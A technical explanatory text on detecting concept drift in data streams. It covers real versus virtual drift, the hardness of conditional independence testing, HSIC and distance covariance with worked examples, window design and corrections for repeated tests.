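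The third hypothesis is worth testing even though a test of (X, Y) also detects real drift, because the two kinds of drift can call for different responses. In an experiment on artificial streams in *What Changed?*, retraining after a change in the rule raised a classifier's accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862. When only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to just 0.896. A less flexible model could gain more from retraining on new inputs.

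### A cross whose labels swap

Some drifts do not change the distribution of the inputs. The 2019 preprint gives the example of data points that form a symmetric cross, with one class on each diagonal, before the two classes swap diagonals.

A simple version has four points, all equally common throughout the stream. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on the rising diagonal, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) lie on the falling one. In the first half of the stream, points on the rising diagonal have label 0 and points on the falling diagonal have label 1. In the second half, the labels are swapped.

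The inputs have the same distribution in both halves, so X and T are independent, and a test of X alone cannot detect the change. Both labels also remain equally common. The mean and variance of each coordinate within each class stay the same too, so a monitor that tracks only these means and variances misses the change, even though it uses the labels.

A test of the pair (X, Y) can detect the swap. The point (1, 1) with label 1 never occurs in the first half and makes up a quarter of the second, so its overall probability is 1/8. If data and time were independent, the probability of drawing this point with this label from the second half would be 1/8 · 1/2 = 1/16, but it is 1/8. In Oda's decomposition, the virtual term is zero and the real term is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the highest possible value for two equally large periods. If only the point (1, 1) had changed its label, the real term would be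 a quarter of that, or 0.17. More generally, if the inputs don't drift and each input has only one label in each period, the real term is ln 2 times the share of inputs whose label has changed.

An error-based detector can easily detect the drift in the cross if labels arrive promptly, because a classifier that was right about every point before the swap is wrong about every point afterwards. Unlike the swap, the moved clusters in the previous section changed the inputs but not the error rate. A test of whether (X, Y) depends on time can detect both kinds of drift.

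Whether a change in the rule also changes the inputs depends partly on what causes what. According to *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026), a change in how the label arises leaves the inputs unchanged if the label has no effect on them. For example, whether a borrower repays a loan cannot alter an application form filled in months earlier, so the forms may not change when repayment gets worse. Likewise, no input monitor can detect a change in the instructions for the people who label the data. But flu causes coughs, so a change in how often people catch it is likely to change the symptoms that a clinic records.

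In Oda's experiments, each test stream had 20,000 points, with a change in the middle. A detector that used only the inputs found a pure input shift 1,000 points after the change but missed every change in the rule. Oda's own monitor, which estimates both terms of the decomposition, detected and correctly classified all 30 drifts 500 to 1,650 points after the change, with no false alarms in 40 runs. This monitor needs labels to detect real drift, so when the labels arrived 1,000 points late, it detected real drift 1,000 points later. The delay did not affect its detection of virtual drift.

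### Why real drift is harder to test for

The first two hypotheses in the table have tests that keep the false-alarm rate at the chosen level whatever the distribution of the data. If data and time are independent, every assignment of the time stamps to the data points is equally likely, so an operator can shuffle the time stamps to see which scores would occur by chance.

For the third hypothesis, the operator may swap time stamps only between points with the same input. This works if the input has few possible values, such as "phone" and "computer", because the operator can test each group separately and combine the results. If the input is continuous, no two points share the same value, so the operator cannot swap any time stamps.

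No method can get around this in general. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved that if a test's false-alarm probability is at most α for every continuous distribution with conditional independence, its power is at most α against every alternative, at any sample size. With α = 5%, such a test would detect a real drift at most 5% of the time, no more often than an alarm that goes off at random 5% of the time. The result also covers a comparison of just two periods, because only the conditioning variable, here the input, has to be continuous.

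The proof hides one variable in the distant decimal places of another. Suppose a bank's rule for which payment amounts count as fraudulent changes at midnight, and we then set the twentieth decimal digit of every amount to 0 before midnight and 1 after. The period can now be read from the exact amount, so the time stamp adds no information about the label, and label and time are conditionally independent given the amount. The altered stream has virtual drift but no real drift, because no exact amount occurs in both periods.

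But the two streams are almost identical, so a test that raises an alarm on the original stream 80% of the time would raise a false alarm on the altered one about 80% of the time. A test that keeps false alarms at 5% therefore has almost no power on the original. The full proof also covers tests that react to tiny differences in the data. A test of (X, Y) doesn't have this problem, because both streams have joint drift and an alarm is correct in either case.

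### Assumptions that restore power

A useful test of real drift has to exclude cases like the altered payments by assumption. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, list four kinds of assumption from the literature. Applied to drift, they are:

- The data follow a known parametric model. If all variables are jointly normal, for example, it is enough to test a partial correlation, the correlation between label and time that remains after a linear adjustment for the input.
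- The distribution of T given X is known or well estimated. This is the case if an operator assigns incoming cases at random to one of two sites and wants to know whether the sites label them differently.
- The relation has a known shape. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) studies relations that only rise or only fall, as when a higher income never makes a default more likely.
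- The conditional distributions are smooth, so that similar inputs have similar distributions of labels and times.

The smoothness assumption rules out the hidden decimal place example, where a tiny change in the amount switches the period. It also makes shuffling possible again, through a local permutation test that sorts the data into bins of similar inputs and shuffles the time stamps only within each bin. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a score at least as high as the original data.

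Bin size involves a trade-off. Suppose a bin contains all loan applicants with incomes between 20,000 and 60,000 euros, and the later applicants in it are poorer. Defaults within the bin will rise even if the relationship between income and default stays the same, and the test may raise a false alarm. Narrower bins reduce this error but leave fewer points to shuffle in each bin. An earlier version of the test used about n^(2/5) bins for n data points, or 16 bins for 1,000 points. Chen and colleagues show that even bins of two points lose at most a constant factor of power under their smoothness conditions.

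Shah and Peters propose a different test, the generalised covariance measure. The operator trains one model to predict the label from the input and another to predict the time from the input. The test multiplies the two models' prediction errors for each data point and checks whether the average product differs from zero. If there is no real drift, the average is close to zero, provided that both models are accurate enough. This mainly requires the product of their mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of data points.

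This test can miss real drift when its effects cancel out, as in the cross. Both models can only predict one half at every point, so every error is +1/2 or −1/2. The product of the two errors is +1/4 on the rising diagonal and −1/4 on the falling one, so it averages to zero. Multiplying the time by the product of the two coordinates before the test would fix this, but the operator has to choose such a transformation without looking at the data.

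Oda's method also depends on the quality of two models. One classifier predicts the period from the input, and the other from the input and the label. If the second is better on new data, the label carries information about the period that the input doesn't, which indicates real drift. The estimate can be too high only if the first classifier predicts less accurately than the best possible one. On the altered payments, a perfect classifier would predict the period from the twentieth decimal place, but a practical one couldn't use that digit, so the method would report real drift.

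Even perfect classifiers cannot detect real drift where the inputs of the two periods don't overlap. When the periods are equally large, the virtual and real terms sum to at most ln 2 (about 0.69). If the virtual term is 0.60, the real term can be at most about 0.09, so a low real term is no evidence that the rule is unchanged. Oda's monitor reports "incomparable" when the virtual term exceeds 90% of ln 2.

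For medical monitoring, Dolin and colleagues suggest testing first for a change in how common each label is and, if there is none, testing for a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Virtual drift alone can still trigger an alarm in the second test, since the inputs can change while each label stays as common as before. They also suggest testing the inputs within each label class. The result of Shah and Peters does not apply to this test because the classes are discrete, but it tests X given Y instead of Y given X. A change in the inputs within a class can be purely virtual, and a pure label shift usually involves real drift but leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged.

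Hinder and colleagues propose a two-step procedure that first tests (X, Y) and then tests Y given X. Only the second test needs an assumption about the form of the distribution.

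## Computing the test: a dependence score and its p-value

An independence test needs a number that measures how strongly data and time depend on each other, and a way to judge whether that number is too high to be due to chance. Hinder and colleagues took both from earlier work on kernels. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence between two variables. *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2007) showed how to tell whether an HSIC value is statistically significant.

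If the distribution changes over time, points from about the same time tend to be more alike than points from different times. HSIC compares every pair of points and measures whether the pairs that are alike are also close in time.

### From kernels to a p-value

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two data points are. The most common choice for numerical data is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²)),

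which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. For a window of n data points with time stamps, the test has five steps:

1. Apply a kernel to every pair of data points. The results form an n × n matrix, K_X.
2. Apply a second kernel to every pair of time stamps. This gives another n × n matrix, K_T.
3. Centre K_T: from each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole matrix. In matrix notation the result is H K_T H, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones.
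4. Multiply each entry of K_X by the matching entry of the centred time matrix, and add up the products. The sum equals trace(K_X H K_T H), and this is the score.
5. Shuffle the time stamps many times and recompute the score each time. The p-value is the share of arrangements that score at least as high as the original one.

After centring, every row and column of the time matrix sums to zero. The score is therefore zero if the data kernel gives every pair the same similarity, whatever its value. Gretton and colleagues divide the score by n², but this doesn't change the p-value because n is the same for every shuffle.

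The last step is a permutation test. It assumes independent draws, so readings that influence each other need a different calibration.

### Eight readings by hand

Suppose a sensor reports A or B at times 1 to 8, and the readings are AAAABBBB. Let the data kernel be 1 if two readings are equal and 0 if they differ, and let the time kernel be linear, i.e. the product of the two times.

Centring a linear kernel amounts to subtracting the mean time, 4.5, from each time before multiplying. The centred times run from −3.5 to 3.5. Since the data kernel is 1 only for equal readings, the score adds up the products of centred times over all pairs of As and all pairs of Bs, including each reading paired with itself. That is the square of the sum for A plus the square of the sum for B:

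(−3.5 − 2.5 − 1.5 − 0.5)² + (0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 + 3.5)² = 64 + 64 = 128.

Four As and four Bs have 70 possible arrangements, all equally likely if there is no drift. Only AAAABBBB and BBBBAAAA score as high as 128, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. A monitor with a cut-off of 0.05 therefore raises an alarm.

With four readings, AABB would be just as clear a change, but two of the six possible arrangements share the highest score, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/3. Even with seven readings it is 2/35, or 0.057, so this test cannot raise an alarm at the 0.05 level with fewer than eight readings.

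### When the old distribution returns

Now suppose the readings are AABBBBAA, as when a fault occurs and an engineer repairs it. The centred times of the As (−3.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 3.5) add up to zero, and so do those of the Bs. The score is therefore 0, the lowest possible, and the p-value is 1. A two-sample test that splits the readings in the middle also misses the change, because AABB and BBAA each contain two As and two Bs.

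A different time kernel can detect this drift. It groups the times into four pairs, (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8), and equals 1 for two times in the same pair and 0 otherwise. Before centring, a pair with two equal readings adds 4 to the score (each reading matches itself and the other, in both orders), and a pair with two different readings adds 2. All four pairs in AABBBBAA have equal readings, so the score before centring is 16. Centring subtracts 1/4 from every entry of the time matrix, and the data matrix contains 32 ones, so the score falls by 8, to 8.

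This is the maximum score. Six of the 70 arrangements reach it, one for each way of choosing which two pairs are A, so p = 6/70, or about 0.086, which is too high for an alarm at the 0.05 level. With 16 readings in the order AAAABBBBBBBBAAAA and the times split into four groups of four, six arrangements still reach the maximum, but out of 12,870, so the p-value falls to about 0.0005.

AAAABBBB also scores 8 with the new kernel, so the p-value for a simple change rises from 0.029 to 0.086. The kernel also misses fast alternation, since ABABABAB has one A and one B in every pair and scores 0. If the kernel grouped the times into only two halves, HSIC would become a two-sample comparison between them and miss AABBBBAA again.

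The time kernel therefore determines which patterns of drift the test can detect and how much power it has against each. An operator who expects a single lasting change can use a kernel that varies slowly over the window, but detecting short faults or cycles requires a kernel that distinguishes shorter stretches of time.

### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

With some kernels, the test can in principle detect any pattern. Every valid kernel corresponds to a way of turning each data point into a list of features, possibly infinitely long, so that the kernel of two points is the inner product of their lists. The equal-or-not kernel, for example, turns A into (1, 0) and B into (0, 1). Averaging the lists over a distribution gives one list that represents the whole distribution. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different average lists.

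The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, unlike the linear kernel. The linear kernel's only feature is the value itself, so it cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean.

If the data kernel and the time kernel are both characteristic, the HSIC of the underlying distribution is zero exactly when data and time are independent. Early versions of this result required "universal" kernels and, according to *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures* (2019), applied only to compact domains, such as numbers between fixed limits. Characteristic kernels removed that restriction. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (Diz-Castro, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga, 2026) proves the equivalence for almost any type of data, as long as the required averages exist.

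HSIC can miss dependence if only one of its two kernels is characteristic. Gretton (2015), in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test*, gives the example of points spread evenly around a circle. A point's height depends on its horizontal position, which restricts the height to two values. These values are equally far above and below the centre, so the mean height is zero at every horizontal position. HSIC with a linear kernel on height is therefore zero, whatever the other kernel is.

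Diz-Castro and colleagues prove that, in general, with a linear kernel on one variable and a characteristic kernel on the other, HSIC is zero exactly when the mean of the first variable does not depend on the second. In drift detection, a linear kernel on time can therefore detect a change only if the mean time differs between reading values. In the sequence AABBBBAA, the mean time is 4.5 for both A and B, so HSIC is zero even though the distribution changes.

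The guarantee applies to the underlying distribution, and a test approaches it only as the data accumulate. For example, a time kernel that is 1 if two times are identical and 0 otherwise is characteristic on the times 1 to 8. But with one reading at each time, every arrangement of four As and four Bs scores 4, so the p-value is always 1. The operator would need several readings at each time before this kernel could detect anything.

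With useful kernels, HSIC can detect dependence that simpler methods miss. In 2007, Gretton and colleagues rotated pairs of independent variables so that they became dependent but stayed uncorrelated, then added up to three dimensions of noise to each variable. Standard correlation tests cannot detect such dependence. A test that divided the space into bins and counted the points in each never detected it in four dimensions, even with 2,048 points. HSIC generally did well when the rotation was close to its maximum but was unreliable for small rotations. Gretton and colleagues also applied HSIC to English and French transcripts of Canadian parliamentary debates. HSIC can be used on text because it needs only a similarity score for each pair of texts.

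### Choosing the bandwidth

The Gaussian kernel still needs a bandwidth, σ. If σ is very small, each point is similar only to itself, and every arrangement gets nearly the same score. If σ is very large, all pairs have nearly the same similarity, and the small differences that remain after centring are nearly proportional to those of a linear kernel. This is because exp(−(t − t′)²/(2σ²)) is then close to 1 − (t − t′)²/(2σ²), and centring removes every term except t·t′/σ².

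The usual compromise is the median rule, which ties σ to the median distance between points. *Deep-testing* (2026) gives it as

σ = √(½ · median of the squared distances).

A pair at the median distance then has a similarity of e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Gretton and colleagues get the same kernel by writing σ² instead of 2σ² in the exponent and setting σ to the median distance. An operator who copies a bandwidth from elsewhere should check which formula it was chosen for.

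For the times 1 to 8, the median distance is 3, so σ is about 2.1. The table compares this setting with the other time kernels, using the equal-or-not kernel for the data throughout.

| Time kernel | AAAABBBB: score | p | AABBBBAA: score | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 128 | 0.03 | 0 | 1 |
| Gaussian, median rule | 8.49 | 0.03 | 3.60 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian, half that bandwidth | 7.52 | 0.03 | 5.53 | 0.11 |
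| Four pairs | 8 | 0.09 | 8 | 0.09 |
| Identical times only | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Halving the bandwidth lowers the p-value for the temporary fault from 18/70 to 8/70 and doesn't change the result for the lasting one. The median rule doesn't account for how quickly the distribution changes, so the bandwidth it gives can easily be too wide for short disturbances.

The median heuristic remains common mainly because it has worked well in practice. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, call it a safe choice in many circumstances but note that little theory explains why. *A Martingale Kernel Independence Test* (2026) uses it in all its experiments.

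Recent work also shows that bandwidths other than the median can do better. *DOMIC* (2026), which presents a detector for changes in the dependence between variables, compares its own statistic with HSIC at bandwidths from a quarter of the median to four times the median. The median was not the best bandwidth for the new statistic in any of the seven cases. The new statistic beat HSIC in all seven when each used its best bandwidth, but in only three when both used a quarter of the median.

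*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026), which applies HSIC to the internal activations of neural networks, found that the square root of the number of dimensions generally worked better than the median rule. This choice suits activations whose values have a standard scale, but for a table with incomes in euros and ages in years, it would make the result depend on the units. With the median rule, incomes would still dominate the distances unless the operator first rescales the columns.

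An operator who is unsure which bandwidth to use can combine several. But running the test at five bandwidths and reporting the lowest p-value would raise the false-alarm rate. One remedy is to put the five scores on a common scale, take the highest, and do the same for every shuffle, so that the p-value accounts for the search over bandwidths. *DUAL* (2025) goes further and learns a diverse set of kernels for a single combined test.

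A single bandwidth chosen by the median rule needs no such correction. The rule uses only the distances among the data points and the distances among the times, so shuffling which point goes with which time leaves the bandwidth unchanged.

### Time stamps, shuffles and computing cost

If the times are missing, an operator can number the data points in order of arrival and use the numbers as time stamps, as Hinder and colleagues suggest. Without drift, the test has the same false-alarm rate with sample order as with real time stamps, but its power to detect drift can differ. For example, if an online shop receives 200 orders in a quiet week and 200 on the day of a sale, real time stamps put all the sale orders close together, and a time kernel with a bandwidth of several days can hardly detect a change at noon that day. With sample order, the sale takes up half the time axis, so the change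 is easier to detect. But sample order also hides gaps, so the last reading before a two-week factory shutdown and the first one after it become neighbours, even though the machines may have rusted in between.

The number of shuffles determines how precise the p-value is. Eight readings have few enough arrangements to list them all, but for a window of 250 points the operator has to draw shuffles at random. If b of B random shuffles score at least as high as the original, the usual p-value is

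p = (b + 1) / (B + 1),

which counts the original order as one of the arrangements and so can never be zero. With 19 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.05. Gretton and colleagues used 200 shuffles and Hinder and colleagues 2,500. For a drift whose exact p-value is 0.05, the standard error is about 0.015 with 200 shuffles and 0.004 with 2,500. Few shuffles don't cause extra false alarms, but a borderline result may change if the operator repeats the test.

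The test can also be run without shuffling. Gretton and colleagues approximated the distribution of scores under the null hypothesis by a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance, calculated from the two kernel matrices. In their experiments this performed the same as 200 shuffles with about a hundredth of the computation. Hinder and colleagues nevertheless chose permutations for drift detection because they performed better. *A Permutation-Free Kernel Independence Test* (2022) modifies the score so that, without dependence, it approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The operator can then compare it with a fixed threshold, such as 1.645 for a cut-off of 0.05. Both shortcuts rely on large-sample approximations, whereas the permutation test controls false alarms at any sample size.

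Each score takes about n² multiplications, because it involves every pair of points. A window of 250 points with 2,500 shuffles takes about 156 million, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. With 10,000 points, the same number of shuffles takes 250 billion, and each matrix takes up 800 megabytes at eight bytes per entry. In the 2019 preprint, the HSIC detector of Hinder and colleagues took 2.6 and 3.6 seconds on two benchmark streams. ADWIN, which processes a single stream of errors, took less than 0.15 seconds on each, and a detector based on a kernel two-sample test took 5.7 and 19.9 seconds.

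Using sample order as the time stamp saves further computation, because every window of 250 points then has the same time stamps, 1 to 250, and therefore the same time matrix. The operator can centre this matrix once, store it with its shuffled versions, and reuse them all. Only the data matrix changes from window to window. The stored matrices for 2,500 shuffles take up about 1.25 gigabytes, or half that if the operator stores only half of each symmetric matrix. With real time stamps, this works only if the data arrive at regular intervals.

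### Distance covariance

Distance covariance uses distances where HSIC uses similarities. The operator computes the distance between every pair of data points and between every pair of times, centres the two matrices as before, multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Two points that are far apart in both value and time raise the score, just as two points that are similar in both raise it under HSIC.

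The two methods are equivalent for a certain kernel. Li, Xu and Zhou (2026), in *Testing for Serial Independence via Auto Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, give it as

k(x, x′) = ‖x‖ + ‖x′‖ − ‖x − x′‖.

The first term is constant along each row of the kernel matrix and the second along each column, so centring removes both. This leaves the centred distance with a minus sign. If the operator uses this kernel for both data and time, the two minus signs cancel, and HSIC equals distance covariance up to a constant factor that depends on the definition.

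This kernel has no bandwidth, so distance covariance is convenient when the operator doesn't know how quickly the data might change. It is also characteristic for ordinary numerical data, but it is still more sensitive to some patterns than others. In the eight-reading example, AAAABBBB has a distance-covariance score of 44 and a p-value of 2/70. AABBBBAA scores 12, and 30 of the 70 arrangements score at least that high, so its p-value is 0.43, compared with 0.26 for the Gaussian kernel with the median rule.

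Distances also have no upper limit, so a few extreme values can dominate the score. Li and colleagues recommend bounded kernels such as the Gaussian for heavy-tailed data, where distance covariance needs extra assumptions about the distribution. Payment amounts are a typical example. A transfer of a million euros is far from every other payment, but its Gaussian similarity to them can't fall below zero.

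### Training a model to predict the time

Another approach is to train a model to predict when each data point arrived. If it predicts the time of new points better than a constant guess does, the data depend on time, so there is drift. The model can learn which features matter, whereas a standard kernel weights each feature by its scale.

The model's prediction target matters as much as the choice of time kernel. A regression model that minimises squared error predicts the mean time for each input. For AABBBBAA, it would predict 4.5 for every reading and miss the drift, as the linear time kernel does. Predicting the squared distance from the middle of the window would reveal the drift, since this averages 9.25 for the As and 1.25 for the Bs.

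Moment trees address this problem. They are decision trees that predict the distribution of the arrival time instead of only its mean. *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2022) uses the leaves of these trees as bins for comparing data from different times. A grid would need far too many bins in high dimensions, while a tree concentrates its splits where they help to predict the time. The operator can also run the HSIC test with a kernel that counts two points as similar if they often end up in the same leaf.

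Predicting the time is a supervised task, so the operator can tune the trees by checking their predictions on held-out points, which is not possible with the median rule. *Suitability of Different Metric Choices* compares moment trees with five other ways of describing the data, including the kernel measure MMD. Each window had 150 points with one drift in the middle, and a time-shuffled copy served as the case without drift. The score was the share of 1,000 runs in which the original window looked more like drift than the shuffled copy, so chance is 0.5.

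On four of the seven data sets, every method scored at least 0.97. The others separated the methods more clearly:

| Data set | Moment trees | MMD | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Rotating hyperplane | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| SEA | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Moment trees were also the only method that still worked on the electricity data after the experimenters added dimensions of pure noise. But every method received the true split point, so the experiment measures how well the methods describe the data, not how well a complete independence test would perform.

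A deep tree can memorise the arrival times of its training points and appear to show drift in any window, so the operator cannot get a valid p-value by training it once and then shuffling only the scores. One valid method is to retrain the trees after every shuffle, which takes 2,500 training runs for 2,500 shuffles. Another is to train on half of the points, chosen at random from the whole window, and apply the permutation test to the other half. This needs only one training run but leaves fewer points for the test. With a small window and a handful of relevant features, a Gaussian kernel is usually the better starting point. Training a model makes more sense when many features are irrelevant and the window is large enough to set points aside for training.

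## Running the test on a live stream: windows and false alarms

The previous section described how to compute the test for a single window of data. A deployed model keeps receiving data, so the operator also has to decide which points to include in the window and how often to run the test.

### A window that adjusts its own length

In their 2019 preprint, Hinder and colleagues adapted ADWIN's adjustable window to independence tests. Their detector, SWIDD (single-window independence drift detector), runs one independence test on the whole window instead of comparing the two parts of every possible split. The operator chooses a cut-off for the p-value and a minimum window size, n_min. The intended algorithm is evidently this:

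1. Start with an empty window.
2. When a data point arrives, add it to the window with its time stamp.
3. If the window holds at least n_min points, test whether data and time are independent.
4. If the test rejects independence, raise an alarm, drop the oldest point and return to step 3.
5. Otherwise, keep the window and wait for the next point.

The loop in the preprint drops a point before every test, including the first. Each arrival therefore adds one point and removes at least one, so a window that starts empty stays empty. The surrounding text describes a window that discards old points after a drift, as ADWIN does, so the loop should drop points only after a test rejects the null hypothesis.

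Suppose a sensor has reported A 100 times and then switches permanently to B. The operator uses a cut-off of 0.01, a minimum window of 20 readings, and the simple kernels from the eight-reading example (equal-or-not for the data, linear for time). The score is highest when all the Bs are at either end of the window, so the p-value is 2 divided by the number of possible arrangements. After the first B it is 2/101, or 0.02, which is too high for an alarm. After the second it is 2/5,151, or 0.0004, and the detector raises an alarm. It then drops As until 18 As and 2 Bs remain, where the p-value is 2/190, just above 0.01.

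The third B triggers another alarm because the window still contains many As. Every later B through the seventeenth does the same, so one change causes 16 alarms. An operator should treat such a run as a single event, or empty the window after the first alarm.

The 2020 ICML paper by Hinder and colleagues keeps the central idea under the name DAWIDD. The 2023 survey by Hinder and colleagues describes DAWIDD as an HSIC test on a single sliding window. A sliding window of fixed length drops its oldest point whenever a new one arrives, whereas SWIDD's window grows while the data look stable.

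SWIDD runs a test after every new point, and the computation each test needs grows with the square of the window's length. In practice, an operator therefore has to set a maximum window size as well as a minimum.

### Window length, delay and power

Khan and Sadaoui summarise the usual advice that small windows suit sudden drifts but may miss gradual ones, while large windows may miss rapid drifts. To see how this trade-off arises, suppose the share of phone users at the music service rises from 50% to 60% and stays there. The table gives the approximate number of users after the change that a test needs to reach 80% power at a cut-off of 0.01.

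| Window | Two-sample test, split at the true change | Two-sample test, split in the middle | Independence test, linear time kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 users | Never | Never | Never |
| 2,000 users | 355 | 760 | 660 |
| 10,000 users | 300 | 1,710 | 1,110 |

A window of 500 users contains too little data to detect this change reliably. Even when the change is exactly in the middle of the window, the power is only 37% for the two-sample tests and 26% for the independence test. Longer windows contain enough data, but a test that splits them in the middle can't detect the change until new users make up a large part of the second half. Longer windows also delay detection by the independence test, but by less.

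The first column shows that the old data do not in themselves make the test worse. A longer window is slightly better if the operator knows the split point in advance. If not, a time kernel that distinguishes shorter stretches of time can make the independence test more sensitive to recent changes.

SWIDD's adaptive window still has the trade-off. After a long stable period the window is long, so SWIDD, like DDM, takes longer to detect a small change. This is another reason to set a maximum window size.

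Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that the drift a detector finds depends on how the operator divides the stream into windows, and not necessarily on the process that produces the data. In their example, the mean of a normal distribution rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 units of time. If the operator splits this period in the middle, the two halves have means of about 2.5 and 7.5, a difference of 5. Because the rise is steady, moving the split doesn't change this difference, so no split recovers the full change of 10 from start to end.

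An independence test needs no split, but its result still depends on where the window starts. A window that covers only the last 10 units of time contains a rise of 1, which is much harder to detect than a rise of 10.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also question whether drift detectors help classifiers. They compared classifiers with and without detectors on 11 real or partly real streams and found that ordinary batch learning often did better than methods that react to drift. Their batch learners included a random forest retrained every 50 points, whether or not anything had changed.

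A baseline that repeats the last label was more accurate than a naive Bayes classifier, with or without DDM. On the electricity data, the baseline was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for naive Bayes alone and 82.4% with DDM. On the forest data, the figures were 91.4%, 56.6% and 79.3%. When successive labels are so often the same, any method that frequently retrains on recent data has an advantage, so higher accuracy after an alarm doesn't prove that the alarm was correct.

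This comparison is good evidence that an operator who cares only about accuracy should compare a detector with a fixed retraining schedule. It provides less evidence about monitors for leaks or faults, where the operator needs to know that something has changed. The detectors tested were DDM, ADWIN and two unsupervised methods, none of which uses an independence test.

### Cycles that hide a change

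Some drifts escape a detector even with unlimited data. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which ones each common arrangement of two windows misses:

- Two adjacent sliding windows of equal length miss every drift that repeats with exactly that length, because each window always covers one full cycle.
- A fixed reference window and a sliding window miss a later drift that repeats with the length of the sliding window, if its average over a cycle equals the average in the reference window.
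- A growing reference window and a sliding window miss a drift that ends before the first comparison, if the distribution then stays at its earlier average.

One experiment tested the theory on streams of 1,000 points that switched periodically between two distributions. A permutation test based on MMD compared adjacent windows of 100 points throughout each stream. In 90% of 500 runs, the smallest p-value in the stream was at least 0.27, so even a lenient cut-off would have raised no alarm in those runs. When the detector used a fixed reference window of 150 points instead, the smallest p-values were close to zero.

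Combining detectors with different windows helps, because a drift then goes undetected only if all of them miss it. According to Hinder and colleagues, detectors that look for any change within a single window, as independence tests do, don't have this blind spot. The time kernel still matters in practice, since the readings AABBBBAA scored zero with a linear time kernel in the previous section.

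An independence test also flags harmless cycles. People use less water at night than in the morning, so a test on pressure readings from a water network will detect a dependence on time every day. An operator looking for leaks wants to ignore this daily pattern.

Hinder and colleagues used the blind spot of two-window detectors to ignore a weekly cycle. They applied ShapeDD, which compares adjacent windows, to pressure readings from a network with a leak. The detector flagged weekends when the windows were one day long, but mainly the leak when they were one week long. They also tried windows of six and a half days to check that the difference came from matching the weekly cycle and not from instability in the algorithm.

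The share of weekend readings in each window explains the difference. With one-day windows, the test can compare a Friday, which has no weekend readings, with a Saturday, which has only weekend readings. A window of six and a half days contains between one and a half and two weekend days, so the shares in two adjacent windows can still differ by up to 8 percentage points. A seven-day window always contains two weekend days, so adjacent windows have the same share.

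The operator can get a similar effect by using the week number as T. If every week follows the same pattern and the window covers whole weeks, the data and the week number are independent. A leak that starts in the fourth week makes them dependent. To compute the p-value, the operator should swap readings only between the same hours of different weeks, such as Mondays at 9 am. This method can also detect a change in the shape of the weekly pattern, but it needs several weeks of data.

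### False alarms from repeated tests

A monitor that runs a test every hour runs 720 tests in 30 days. At a cut-off of 0.01, it will raise 720 · 0.01 = 7.2 false alarms on average even if nothing changes. If the tests were independent, the chance of a month without a false alarm would be 0.07%. Overlapping windows give neighbouring tests similar results, so false alarms tend to cluster and months without one are more common, but the average is still 7.2.

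Podkopaev, Blöbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing*, demonstrated the problem using HSIC. They generated pairs of independent normal variables and ran a permutation test at 12 sample sizes, from 50 to 600. A single test at any one size had the correct false-alarm rate. When they added data to the same sample and repeated the test at each size, the chance of at least one false alarm rose above the chosen level.

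The simplest remedy is to run fewer tests. One test a day at the same cut-off gives 0.3 false alarms a month, but it can delay detection by up to an extra day. If the window covers a week, much of the information from hourly tests is redundant because consecutive windows share 167 of their 168 hours.

Another remedy is a stricter cut-off. An operator who can investigate one false alarm a month can keep the hourly tests and use a cut-off of 1/720, or about 0.0014. To limit the chance of any false alarm during the month to 5%, the operator can divide 0.05 by 720 to get a cut-off of about 0.00007. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it works however much the windows overlap.

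Lowering the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.00007 roughly doubles the data the test needs for the same power in the phone example. The test also needs at least 14,399 shuffles for the p-value to fall that low. With the 2,500 that Hinder and colleagues used, the monitor would never raise an alarm.

A stream with no fixed end needs cut-offs that keep shrinking. Podkopaev and colleagues use α/(t(t + 1)) for the t-th test, because these values add up to α over an unlimited number of tests. With α = 0.05, the cut-off for the 720th test is about 0.0000001, and the test would need more than ten million shuffles to produce a p-value that low. Podkopaev and colleagues note that such corrections generally lead to low power.

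### Tests that allow constant checking

A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however often the operator checks the result. Podkopaev and colleagues built a sequential independence test based on betting against the null hypothesis. A player starts with a capital of 1 and stakes part of it on each new piece of data, at odds that are fair if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100.

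If the null hypothesis is false, a well-chosen bet makes the capital grow. Podkopaev and colleagues give the example of an even-money bet that wins with probability 3/5. A player who stakes a fifth of the capital each time increases it by about 2% per round in the long run and typically reaches 100 after about 230 rounds. Staking two fifths each time leads to ruin, even though the odds favour the player.

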